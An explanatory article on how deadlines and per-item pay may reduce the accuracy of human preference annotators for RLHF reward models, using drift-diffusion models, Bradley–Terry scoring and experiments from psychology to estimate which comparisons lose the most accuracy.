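# Time pressure, piece-rate pay and speed–accuracy tradeoffs in preference annotation

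## What does a preference annotator do, and how can the work be timed and paid?

In preference annotation, a paid or volunteer annotator compares two items and records which is better. It is best known for its use in training language models, where the items are usually two answers to the same question. Developers use the recorded choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

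Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (latest revision September 2026), estimates that a single human preference costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. AI models now supply many of these judgments, but leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. These prices give buyers a reason to want labels quickly, as does a fixed payment per label for the annotators who produce them. Psychologists use the term speed–accuracy tradeoff for the loss of accuracy that follows when the same person decides the same kind of question faster. In preference annotation, the size of that loss and where it occurs depend first on what the work involves.

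### One comparison, from prompt to reward model

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes its annotation task in unusual detail, including the instructions and the pay. The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 16 whose choices on a qualification test best matched their own. A small language model wrote two answers to each of about 10,000 instructions. The annotator saw the instruction, any text that came with it, and both answers. The guidelines suggested considering helpfulness, natural language, factual accuracy and personal aesthetics, and let the annotator decide how to weigh them. In one training example, the instruction is to paraphrase the question "What is the capital of France?" One answer names Paris. The other is better because it rewords the question, as the instruction asks.

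The annotator then marked one response as either "better" or "slightly better" than the other, with no option for a tie. About 18% of the recorded choices were "slightly better". Before training, the researchers merged these with the stronger choices, keeping only which response was preferred. This is common practice. Anthropic's early work used an eight-step preference scale and, as Lambert notes, also kept only the direction.

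To turn wins and losses into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of preferring one item is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. For a difference of 1, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, that an annotator will choose A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. If the annotator chooses A, the penalty is 0.31. If the annotator chooses B, it is 1.31. The larger penalty comes with a larger correction, so an accidental click on the worse answer moves the scores more than a correct click on the better one. The formula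 doesn't include response time, so a choice made in five seconds has the same weight as one made in five minutes.

Comparisons have also become longer since 2023. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators. Each annotator rated their preference on a six-point scale, justified it in one or two sentences, and could search the web to check facts. The answers averaged 1,695 characters and the conversations before them 2,638. Two answers and their context therefore come to about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 English words, which take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Answers from the model that Dubois and colleagues used averaged only 278 characters. Reading took much less time in that older task, so a time allowance that was comfortable for it might not cover the reading in a newer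 one.

### What counts as accurate when taste is involved

Accuracy is how often an annotator's choices match a stated reference. The reference is obvious when one answer to a sum is right and the other is wrong, but many preference questions have no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gathered 31,250 human judgments of responses to open-ended prompts, where several responses could be equally valid. The spread of labels varied substantially from one example to the next. Even on factual questions, the preferred answer may be incorrect, because when both answers are wrong the annotator can only pick the less wrong one.

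Researchers therefore have to choose a reference, and the choice affects what "inaccurate" means. They can mix in gold questions, which are items with known answers, or compare annotators' ratings with experts' judgments. *Play Favorites* (2025) used both to check annotators who were rating answers one at a time. Its attention checks were answers that the researchers had altered to deserve low scores, and its gold set was 210 items rated by a team with more training. Attention checks are good at catching people who do not read, but they are less informative about whether someone who does read is weighing two decent answers with care.

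A third possible reference is the majority vote. In *AlpacaFarm*, a single annotator matched the majority of three others on 66% of comparisons. The remaining third is hard to interpret because both carelessness and honest differences in taste lower agreement. For studying haste, the most useful reference is probably the annotator's own unhurried judgment of the same items, because taste then stays roughly fixed while the time allowed changes.

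Consistency, a separate measure, is how often the same person makes the same choice when shown the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of it. Participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer as before 68% of the time.

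High consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Annotators in *AlpacaFarm* preferred the longer answer in 62% of cases. Someone in a hurry who always picked the longer answer, without reading either, would be perfectly consistent, and two people who did this would always agree. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, James (2026) notes that agreement shows that annotators apply a scheme in the same way, but not that they measure the right thing. James also warns that tight deadlines can inflate agreement, because people under pressure fall back on the same superficial cues.

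Published agreement figures also need care because filtering can raise them. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded comparisons on which even these differed widely. They then reported a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and attributed it partly to the filtering.

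### Close pairs

A close pair is a comparison whose two items differ little in value to the person judging them. This difference is the value gap, v. Some pairs in *AlpacaFarm* differed only in punctuation, and these were close for almost anyone. The items in a close pair don't have to be similar, though. Two poems with nothing in common can be a close pair for a reader who likes them equally and an easy choice for another reader.

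Because v is not directly observable, researchers often use the strength of preference that the annotator reports instead. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants favoured the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance. The researchers still considered the weaker preferences too unreliable to use, and built their reward model on 291 clear ones out of 821 usable judgments.

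Reported preference strength is only a rough guide to how close two responses are. Dubois and colleagues asked annotators to use the "slightly better" options as little as possible, so their figure of 18% probably understates the share of close pairs. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one vendor, Scale AI, mostly gave firm preferences, while those from another, Translated, clustered around slight ones. The researchers suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, although the prompts also differed. Hurried annotators also choose the strength label in a hurry, which is a further problem for any study of haste.

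### How annotators are paid

Under a piece rate, the annotator receives a fixed payment for each completed item, however long it takes. The payment is usually the estimated time per item multiplied by a target hourly wage. For *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), the researchers did the annotation themselves for six hours and counted how much they finished. They then offered five students $0.50 per example, which they estimated was enough to reach the minimum wage. The estimate holds only if the students work about as fast as the researchers who designed the task.

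Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair compensation of crowdsourcing work*, examined how accurate such estimates are. Across three online surveys that paid a flat amount, 76.5% of participants finished quickly enough to earn more than the intended hourly wage and 23.5% earned less. The slower group may include less skilled, distracted and more careful workers, who all receive the same payment under a flat rate.

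In principle, annotators paid by the hour earn the same rate however fast they work. Hourly pay is common for specialists. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), for example, the data company Snorkel AI typically paid expert annotators $100 to $150 an hour. But some advertised hourly rates are actually piece rates. On Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for research, the researcher estimates a study's length and sets a fixed reward. Prolific's *Estimated vs average reward per hour* gives the example of £3 for 20 minutes, which the platform displays as £9 an hour. A participant who takes 30 minutes still receives £3, or £6 an hour. Prolific's *Dynamic rewards* describes an alternative, now available for some studies, that pays participants in proportion to the time they spend actively working.

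Employers can also combine hourly pay with a quota of items to complete. A quota of 40 comparisons an hour leaves 90 seconds for each, and an annotator who falls behind has to make up the time. Finally, employers can pay a bonus for work that meets some standard. This requires measuring quality, which Salminen and colleagues point out is sometimes impossible for subjective tasks. Bonuses are therefore easiest to attach to gold questions, which are seldom the comparisons where taste matters most.

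### Where time pressure comes from

The most visible source of time pressure is an enforced limit. On Mechanical Turk, the person who posts a task must specify how many seconds a worker has to complete it. *HIT attributes*, part of Amazon's guide to the platform, gives the example of a task that expires after 300 seconds, and advises a limit long enough for a worker who runs into difficulties. According to the AWS command reference, work not finished in time counts as abandoned and the task becomes available to someone else. A task may contain many comparisons (15 in *AlpacaFarm*). The limit then applies to the whole batch, and the annotator decides how to divide the time.

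An expected time puts less pressure on annotators than a time limit. Prolific shows participants both an intended completion time and a maximum. Prolific's *Why does my submission show as timed out* explains that researchers typically do not pay people who exceed the maximum, even those who had finished but had not yet clicked to submit. Participants who exceed only the intended time do not lose pay for it, but it shows them what pace the researcher expects.

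Piece-rate pay creates a third kind of pressure, even without a timer. An annotator who spends another minute on one item loses the money they could have earned in that minute on the next. This is true only if more work is available, but on a large project it usually is.

### AlpacaFarm's terms as an example

The terms that Dubois and colleagues offered in 2023 show how this works. They told annotators that they aimed to pay $15 an hour on average, that a comparison should usually take no more than a minute, and that they would therefore pay $0.25 per pair. The target assumes 60 seconds a pair. At any other speed the wage is different:

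| Seconds per pair | Pairs per hour | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | $22.50 |
| 60 | 60 | $15.00 |
| 90 | 40 | $10.00 |

An annotator who slows from 40 seconds a pair to 90 earns less than half as much per hour. At the 40-second pace, spending ten extra seconds on a difficult pair means giving up about six cents, a quarter of the fee for that pair. These terms give annotators a reason to hurry, even though the researchers set a reasonable target and imposed no 60-second cutoff.

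The median annotator in fact earned $21 an hour, which works out to about 43 seconds a pair if the piece rate accounts for all of it. This does not show that anyone was careless, since the answers were short and the researchers may have overestimated the time needed. On longer material that takes four minutes to read per comparison, $0.25 a pair would come to $3.75 an hour, without counting any time spent deciding.

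The fee is also the same for every pair, even though some pairs take longer to judge. If an annotator takes 30 seconds on a clear pair and 90 on a close one, they earn the equivalent of $30 an hour on the first and $10 on the second. The comparisons that need the most thought then pay the least per minute, and the easiest way to earn more is to stop deliberating on them. James criticises uniform payment per item on similar grounds and recommends higher pay for more complex items.

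An incentive to work quickly may not make annotators less careful, because they may have their own standards or fear losing access to the work if they fail a check. Two claims therefore need testing. The first is that deadlines and payment per item make annotators less careful, and so less accurate. The second is that accuracy falls most on close pairs. The second claim is not obvious, because even an unhurried annotator is often unsure about a close pair and so has less accuracy to lose.

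## Why are faster decisions less accurate?

A person comparing two items rarely sees at once which is better. They notice a strength in one and a fault in the other, and judge from a series of impressions that don't all agree. Someone who decides quickly relies on fewer impressions, so misleading ones are less likely to cancel out. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, expresses this idea mathematically and predicts both what a person will choose and how long they will take.

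### How the model works

Suppose an annotator has read answers A and B and is now weighing them. In the model, a running total of evidence starts at zero, and each new impression moves it up, towards A, or down, towards B. The annotator chooses A if the total reaches an upper threshold, b, or B if it reaches a lower threshold, −b. The decision time is how long the total takes to reach either threshold.

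If A is better by a value gap of v, the total drifts upward by v per second on average, while random noise pushes it above or below that trend. With unit noise, a common simplification, the random part has a standard deviation of √t after t seconds. If v = 0.1 and we ignore the thresholds, the total would average 0.4 after 4 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, so the noise would almost hide the drift. After 100 seconds, the average and the standard deviation would both be 10. Longer deliberation is more informative because the drift grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with the square root of time.

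With a low threshold, a short run of misleading impressions is enough to produce the wrong choice. Myers, Interian and Moustafa (2022), in *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*, interpret the threshold as a person's level of caution. Researchers often assume that it is at least partly under conscious control, since people can work faster or more carefully when asked. The drift, by contrast, depends on how easy the items are to tell apart and how much attention the person gives them.

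Response time also includes the time it takes to take in the items and record the choice. Myers and colleagues give typical values of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds for laboratory tasks. For preference annotators, reading alone can take minutes, and Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, point out that this part may vary with the text. The threshold affects only the deliberation after reading, though this separation is a simplification because annotators probably start forming an opinion while they read. When the answers are long, an annotator can save more time by skimming than by lowering their threshold. Skimming would probably reduce the drift, because the annotator would have less information to judge by.

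### Accuracy and decision time

The model leads to two short formulas. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which uses response times to learn people's preferences more efficiently, gives both. With unit noise they are:

Accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

Mean decision time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

The first formula comes from comparing each possible path of the evidence with its mirror image. If a path ends at the correct threshold, b, its mirror image ends at −b. The path to b is exp(2bv) times as likely as its mirror image, however long it takes. The odds of a correct choice are therefore exp(2bv) to 1, and converting these odds to a probability gives the formula.

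In the second formula, tanh(bv) is the probability of a correct choice minus the probability of a wrong one. Since correct choices end at b and wrong ones at −b, the total ends on average at b · tanh(bv). The total rises by v per second on average, so the mean decision time is b · tanh(bv) / v.

Suppose a careful annotator with a threshold of 5 and a hasty one with a threshold of 2.5 both judge a close pair with a value gap of 0.1. The careful annotator is right 73% of the time and deliberates for about 23 seconds on average. The hasty annotator is right 62% of the time and deliberates for about 6 seconds on average. These values are illustrative, not measured from real annotators. Later sections use the same example.

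Each additional point of accuracy takes more time as the threshold rises. Guessing immediately would give 50% accuracy. The hasty annotator gains 12 percentage points over guessing in 6 seconds, and the careful annotator spends another 17 seconds to gain only 11 more. A third annotator with a threshold of 10 would reach 88% in about 76 seconds. Someone who stops after a few seconds on a close pair may therefore be using their time reasonably, even though a more careful label would be better for training a reward model.

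Close pairs also take the longest to decide. As v approaches 0, the mean decision time approaches b², which is 25 seconds for the careful annotator and 6.25 for the hasty one. Halving the threshold therefore cuts the time on a near-tie to a quarter. On a clear pair, where drift outweighs noise, the mean time is roughly b/v, so halving the threshold cuts the time only by about half.

### The connection to the Bradley–Terry model

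The accuracy formula is identical to the Bradley–Terry model if the difference between the reward model's scores, r_A − r_B, equals 2bv. If researchers ignore how long each choice took, the drift-diffusion model therefore reduces to Bradley–Terry, and the threshold sets the scale of the scores. For the careful annotator, the close pair has a score difference of 1, which gives the 73% in the previous section's example. For the hasty annotator, the difference is only 0.5, although the answers and the annotator's opinion of them are the same.

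Choices alone can't show whether an annotator was hasty or the pair was close. A careful annotator judging a pair with a gap of 0.05 would also be right 62% of the time. Decision times would distinguish the two cases, because the careful annotator would take about 24 seconds on average and the hasty one 6. However, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times. Their method also assumes that all annotators share one threshold, which would be false if some hurried more than others. They compare this assumption to using a single "temperature" in the Bradley–Terry model, meaning that everyone's choices are equally random for a given difference in value.

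### An experiment with snack foods

In the model, faster decisions are less accurate because the threshold is lower. *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time* (Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues, 2010) tested this on choices that were a matter of taste. Eight Caltech students came to two one-hour sessions after three hours without food. In each session, they first rated 50 snacks, such as potato chips and candy bars, from −2 to 2 by how much they wanted to eat them. They then made about 750 choices between two snacks with different ratings. At the end, they had to eat the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial, so they had a reason to choose what they liked.

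In one session, the researchers asked participants to choose only once they were sure, and in the other, to choose as quickly as possible. The pressure came only from these instructions, with no deadline and no difference in pay. The two pictures appeared together for 20 milliseconds, and participants chose by moving their eyes to the left or right. A choice counted as accurate if the participant picked the picture they had rated higher.

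| | Low time pressure | High time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.2% | 75.7% |
| Mean response time | 574 ms | 426 ms |
| Mean response time, closest pairs | 616 ms | 433 ms |
| Mean response time, easiest pairs | 517 ms | 401 ms |
| Fitted threshold | 0.102 | 0.060 |
| Fitted drift per rating point | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Fitted variation in drift between trials | 0.129 | 0.218 |

All eight participants were faster under pressure. Accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points on average, but the drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = .09). Six participants became less accurate and two became more accurate, one of them by 14 points.

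The researchers then fitted the model to each person's choices and response times. They set the noise to 0.1 rather than 1, so their thresholds are on a different scale from those in the example above. The average threshold fell by about 40% (p = .033), and every threshold in the hurried session was lower than every threshold in the unhurried one. The drift per rating point barely changed (p = .78). Participants therefore seem to have gathered information about the snacks at the same average rate in both sessions, but required less of it when they hurried.

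Time pressure shortened the average response by 183 milliseconds on the closest pairs, where the ratings differed by one point, and by 116 milliseconds on the easiest, where they differed by four. A lower threshold should produce this pattern, since close pairs take longest to reach a high threshold. The next section examines whether accuracy also falls most on close pairs.

The threshold may not fully explain the loss of accuracy, because the drift also varied more from trial to trial under pressure, although this change was again not significant at the 5% level (p = .09). Milosavljevic and colleagues suggest that people who process the items for less time may measure their value less precisely. They also say that their results were probably only marginally significant because they had so few participants. With eight people, one or two unusual participants can change an average considerably,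 even if each person makes about 1,500 choices. The experiment supports the model's account of haste, but it is weak evidence for the size of the accuracy loss. It is even weaker evidence about annotators, because they read for minutes, while the participants only glanced at two familiar snacks.

### Why quick answers are often the more accurate ones

People answer easy questions quickly, so researchers who examine response times often find that the quick choices are the accurate ones, which only seems to contradict the findings above. In the snack experiment, participants were both faster and more accurate when the ratings were further apart, whether or not they were under pressure.

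The careful annotator from the example shows how this happens. Suppose that half of the pairs are close, with a gap of 0.1, and half are clear, with a gap of 0.5. The annotator is right 99% of the time on the clear pairs, which take about 10 seconds each, and 73% of the time on the close pairs, which take 23 seconds each. The threshold is 5 throughout, so the quick labels are more accurate only because the clear pairs are easier to judge. Someone who sorts the labels by time might miss this and conclude that hurrying does no harm. But if a manager asks for faster work and the threshold falls to 2.5, accuracy will fall on both kinds of pair.

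Whether faster decisions are less accurate depends on who decides when to stop, the annotator or someone else. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) considers a person who must answer at a fixed moment and picks whichever item the evidence favours by then. More time always helps this person. On the close pair, with no threshold, accuracy would be 60% after 6 seconds, 68% after 23 and 84% after 100. A person who chooses when to stop can answer as soon as the evidence is strong, so their quick answers are often good ones. The paper cites earlier research in which quick answers were more accurate under normal conditions but less accurate when participants had an incentive to be fast.

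In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025) analysed 84 people who judged whether a rapid series of dots contained more red or more blue. A correct answer earned 100 points, minus 2 points for each second taken. Participants who took longer on average were also more accurate than other participants, with a correlation of 0.57 between time and accuracy. Those with higher fitted thresholds were slower and more accurate, as the model predicts. Everyone faced the same kind of task, so differences in time mostly reflected differences in caution rather than difficulty.

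People can also answer quickly because they have given up. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) analyses a person who weighs the time spent deciding against the benefit of a better choice. This person decides quickly on very easy problems, because the answer soon becomes clear, and on very hard ones, because finding the answer would take too long to be worth it. Decisions take longest at intermediate difficulty. An annotator faced with two long technical answers in an unfamiliar field might reasonably guess within seconds.

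Researchers can't tell from timing logs alone whether haste reduced accuracy in ordinary annotation work, because a ten-second label might come from a clear pair, a hasty annotator or a pair so hard that the annotator gave up. To measure the effect of haste, they need to vary the time pressure while keeping the pairs and annotators comparable.

### Deliberation when time is costly

So far the threshold has stayed the same throughout each decision. This makes sense for someone who knows how large the gap in quality is but not which answer is better. If the evidence is still balanced after a minute, they can attribute that to chance and keep the same threshold. Annotators don't usually know the size of the gap, so a minute of balanced evidence suggests to them that the answers are about equally good. Further deliberation is then less worthwhile, because choosing the wrong answer would matter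 little.

In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (2018), Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki work out how such a person should behave. The person begins with a rough expectation of each item's value and updates it as impressions arrive. Each second of deliberation has the same cost, c. The person stops when the expected benefit of thinking a moment longer falls below that cost, and then chooses the item that seems better.

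Under these assumptions, the estimated difference in value that is large enough to justify stopping falls steadily as deliberation continues. The threshold on the accumulated evidence also approaches zero eventually, although it can rise for a while first. After enough time has passed, it is close to:

b(t) = 1 / (2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²))

Here σ₀ is the person's initial uncertainty about each item's value and α is the noise in their impressions. A person choosing a house should start with a higher threshold than one choosing lunch, because houses differ more in value. The threshold falls as time t passes. In this approximation, doubling the cost of time halves the threshold at every moment. In the exact solution, too, a higher cost makes people decide earlier, and their choice at any given stopping time is no more likely to be correct.

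A falling threshold is a second reason why quick answers can be more accurate, even among answers to a single pair. With a fixed threshold, an annotator's quick and slow answers to the same pair are equally accurate, because the accuracy formula does not include response time. Suppose instead that the threshold starts near 5 and falls to 2.5 as the annotator deliberates. On the close pair, an answer given near the start would be right about 73% of the time and a later one only 62%, because the annotator would by then accept weaker evidence.

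Fudenberg and colleagues checked the idea against food choices that 39 people had made in an earlier experiment. A falling threshold fitted significantly better than a fixed one for 36 of them. Directly comparing the times of correct and incorrect choices was less decisive, because the difference was significant for only 12 people, though all 12 were faster when they were correct.

Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, ran a closer test. Participants watched dots moving left and right among others moving at random, and earned money in proportion to the number moving in the direction they chose. As in the theory, the harder it was to tell the options apart, the less the choice mattered. A model with a falling threshold fit 21 of 23 participants best. For a given difference in value, decisions that took a second longer were about one percentage point less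 accurate. Decisions took around four seconds on average, which is closer to annotation times than the half-second choices between snacks, but still far from them.

Researchers disagree about how often thresholds fall during a decision. Bhui cites a large 2015 reanalysis of perceptual experiments that mostly favoured fixed thresholds. Milosavljevic and colleagues also found that a falling threshold didn't improve their model once the drift could vary between trials. A deadline may give people another reason to lower their threshold, since an unfinished decision is worth nothing when time runs out. *Caution in decision-making under time pressure is mediated by timing ability* (2019) reports evidence that participants did lower their thresholds as a deadline approached. Whether the threshold stays fixed or falls during a decision, a person who sets it lower will be faster and less accurate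 on the same pair.

Slower decisions are also not always better for the person making them. Bhui describes an experiment by Oud and colleagues (2016) in which participants earned more when given individually tailored deadlines. The gain averaged only 15 cents on payments of about $18, but it suggests that some people deliberate longer than is worthwhile.

When an annotator paid per item spends longer on one item, they mainly lose the pay they could have earned on the next. In the theory, as in the snack experiment, people receive the item they choose, so they gain directly from choosing well. An annotator receives the same fee whichever answer they pick, so their reasons to deliberate must come from elsewhere, such as their own standards, an interest in the task or the risk of failing a check. If none of these matters to them, they maximise their earnings with a threshold of zero, which means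 clicking at random as fast as the software allows.

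## On which comparisons does haste cost the most accuracy?

An annotator who clicks at random loses almost 50 percentage points of accuracy on pairs that a careful judge finds obvious, and none on true ties. Ordinary haste is milder, and its effect is harder to predict because a hurried annotator cuts the most time from close pairs but has less accuracy to lose on them. The drift-diffusion model provides a way to weigh these two effects.

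### The loss at each value gap

In the model, the odds of a correct choice are exp(2bv) to 1. Halving the threshold, b, halves the exponent and so takes the square root of the odds. An annotator with odds of 9 to 1 (90% accuracy) drops to 3 to 1 (75%), a loss of 15 points. Odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1, which lowers accuracy from 99% to 91%, and odds of 1 to 1 do not change.

The table applies this to the careful annotator from the previous section, whose threshold is 5, and the hasty one, whose threshold is 2.5.

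| Value gap | Careful accuracy | Hasty accuracy | Points lost | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 18.8 |
| 0.05 | 62% | 56% | 6.0 | 18.3 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 62% | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 73% | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| 0.4 | 98% | 88% | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.6 | nearly 100% | 95% | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The loss is largest on moderately close pairs. If the hasty annotator's odds are q to 1, the careful annotator's are q² to 1, and the loss is:

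Loss = q²/(1 + q²) − q/(1 + q)

The loss of accuracy is largest when q is about 2.89, where accuracy falls from 89% to 74%. In the example, this happens at a gap of 0.21. Whatever the original threshold, halving it lowers accuracy most on pairs that a careful annotator gets right about nine times in ten.

As haste increases, the largest loss of accuracy shifts towards clearer pairs. When the threshold drops very slightly, the loss is largest on pairs that annotators judge correctly about 82% of the time when careful. When it drops to a quarter of its original value, the loss is largest on pairs where accuracy falls from 94% with care to 67% in haste.

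On a true tie, neither item is better, so haste can't reduce accuracy, and it saves the most time. *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* shows that people can take longer to choose when there is no right answer to find. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. When the dots had no common direction, accuracy was at chance, and the choices that happened to count as correct took about 920 milliseconds, compared with about 490 for correct choices when all the dots moved together. In the table, each second saved lowers accuracy by a third of a point at a gap of 0.05 and by 1.4 points at a gap of 0.4, so saving time on near-ties loses the least accuracy.

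Whether haste reduces accuracy most on close pairs therefore depends on what counts as close. The small repeat test of AI answers described in the first section gives a rough estimate for preference annotation. Someone who picks the answer they usually prefer with probability p, independently each time, will repeat a choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². The repeat rates in that test imply a p of about 85% for choices participants had called "much better" and about 71% for those they had called "slightly better". Halving the threshold would lower accuracy by about 14 points on the first group and 10 on the second. If so, haste reduces accuracy more on pairs that annotators consider fairly clear than on pairs they consider close. The estimate is uncertain because the test was small and each group probably mixes pairs with very different gaps.

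### Experiments on speed and accuracy

In *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, 13 people judged the motion of dots when it was easy to see. When the instructions stressed speed instead of accuracy, their average response time fell from 593 to 498 milliseconds and their accuracy fell from 98% to 90%. These accuracy figures are close to those in the table's row for a gap of 0.4.

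The task in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* was harder, because only 20% of the dots moved in the same direction. When the researchers asked 32 participants to be fast instead of accurate, response times fell from 832 to 650 milliseconds, but accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 76.2%. Halving the threshold would have reduced accuracy to about 66%.

The harder task lost less accuracy, but these results don't show at what difficulty the loss is greatest. In the basic model, the easier task's fall from 98% to 90% implies that the threshold dropped by about 44%, while the harder task's fall from 78.8% to 76.2% implies a drop of only 11%. The two groups may have responded differently to being told to hurry. A direct test would need the same people to judge pairs at several levels of difficulty under both instructions.

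*Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks* used this design with 11 patients who had Parkinson's disease. Either 8% (hard) or 50% (easy) of the dots moved together. Instructions to be fast shortened responses by 180 milliseconds on hard trials and 77 milliseconds on easy ones, consistent with the last column of the table, but the reductions did not differ significantly as a percentage of response time.

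The range of difficulty researchers choose can also determine what they find. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* (2016), which studied how people compare quantities of dots, predicts from the diffusion model that errors will follow difficulty more closely in people who favour speed. In the table, this is true for the clearer pairs. As the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.6, the hasty annotator's accuracy rises by 22 points and the careful annotator's by only 12, because the careful annotator is already near 100%. Below a gap of 0.2, the careful annotator's accuracy rises more, by 38 points compared with 23. An experiment that used only gaps above 0.2 would therefore find that haste lowers accuracy most on its hardest pairs, while one that used only gaps below 0.2 would find that it lowers accuracy least there.

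Gold questions, which are used to check annotators, usually have clear answers. A hasty annotator who gets 95% of them right looks reliable but could be losing 15 percentage points of accuracy on moderately close pairs.

### What could move the peak

The table assumes that a given pair always produces the same drift. In practice, an annotator's attention wanders, and they may notice different things in the same answers on different days. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis et al., 2018) describes a fuller version of the diffusion model in which the drift varies from trial to trial. On some trials the drift can point towards the worse item, and more deliberation then makes the annotator surer of the wrong choice.

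If the drift varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the careful annotator gains less from taking more time, so haste reduces accuracy less. The loss now peaks at about 9 points instead of 15, and at a gap of about 0.3 instead of 0.21. The pairs with the largest loss are still ones that the careful annotator gets right 87% of the time. The careful annotator's accuracy on a pair may be a better guide to how much haste reduces accuracy there than the gap, which nobody can observe.

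Haste could also reduce the drift. Dutilh and colleagues cite a memory experiment by Arnold, Bröder and Bayen in which a change in participants' caution had a large effect on the fitted drift as well as the threshold. If the drift falls by the same proportion on every pair, the pattern in the table stays the same, because accuracy depends only on the product of threshold and drift. A 20% cut in drift lowers accuracy as much as a 20% cut in the threshold.

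Skimming a text is unlikely to have such an even effect. For example, two long answers might explain how to work out the monthly payment on a loan. Both are well written, but one makes an arithmetic error in its last line. An annotator who reads to the end finds the choice clear and is right, say, 98% of the time. A skimmer who notices the error only half the time, and otherwise guesses, is right 74% of the time. That is a loss of 24 points on a pair that would rank among the safer ones in the table. If the flawed answer is also more polished, skimmers who miss the error will tend to prefer it, and their accuracy could fall below 50%.

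For long answers, then, haste may reduce accuracy the most on pairs where the better answer becomes clear only after reading both in full. Dot experiments can't test this, because the evidence is on the screen from the start. Dzionara and Witzig (2024), in *Behavioral Time Choices in Speed-Accuracy Trade-offs*, note that researchers have studied the tradeoff extensively in perception and movement but have little evidence on more deliberate economic decisions.

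### Do people lower their threshold on hard choices?

The table's figures also depend on the assumption that haste lowers the threshold equally on every pair. An annotator facing a deadline might lower it more on close pairs, because they risk not finishing those in time. Accuracy on close pairs would then fall further than the table shows.

Vassena, Deraeve and Alexander reported such an effect in 2020. Twenty-two participants each made 160 choices between two pairs of abstract images. They had learned beforehand that each image was worth between €0.10 and €0.80, and they received the value of one image drawn at random from the pair they chose. If they took longer than 750 milliseconds, they earned nothing on that trial. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model with separate fixed thresholds for easy and hard choices, and the threshold for hard choices was lower. They concluded that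 people deliberately require less evidence when the options are similar, so that they answer in time.

Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026) reanalysed the data in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*. When they repeated the original analysis, they found the same difference in thresholds, but the fitted model predicted many more very slow responses than participants had made. The model matched the response times much better when they let the threshold fall steadily during each choice. In the best-fitting version, hard choices no longer had lower thresholds, and if anything had slightly higher ones.

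A threshold that falls as a person decides can produce the original result, even if it falls in the same way on every trial. Evidence builds up more slowly on hard choices than on easy ones, so people usually decide later, when the threshold is lower. A model that allows only fixed thresholds has to represent this as a lower threshold for hard choices. Ritz and colleagues checked this by simulating choices from a different model, in which difficulty had no influence on the threshold. The fixed-threshold analysis still found a lower threshold for hard choices.

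They also found that participants had paid more attention to the better image in each pair. As a result, pairs that the original design treated as different only in difficulty also differed in overall value. They question the original theory's logic too, because a person who lowered the threshold for two similar options would already have to know the options' values, and would then have little left to decide.

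The reanalysis seems more convincing, mainly because its model reproduces the response times. Ritz and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only one small study. They also acknowledge that their method of comparing models favoured falling thresholds, though this bias was much smaller than the difference they observed.

The dispute has limited importance for accuracy on close pairs, because under a tight deadline people decide those pairs on weaker evidence whether they intend to or not. Suppose the threshold has typically fallen to 2 by the time someone decides a pair with a gap of 0.1, but only to 3 for a pair with a gap of 0.2. Compared with the careful annotator's fixed threshold of 5, accuracy falls by 13 percentage points at a gap of 0.1 and 11 at a gap of 0.2. The largest losses would then be on closer pairs than in the table.

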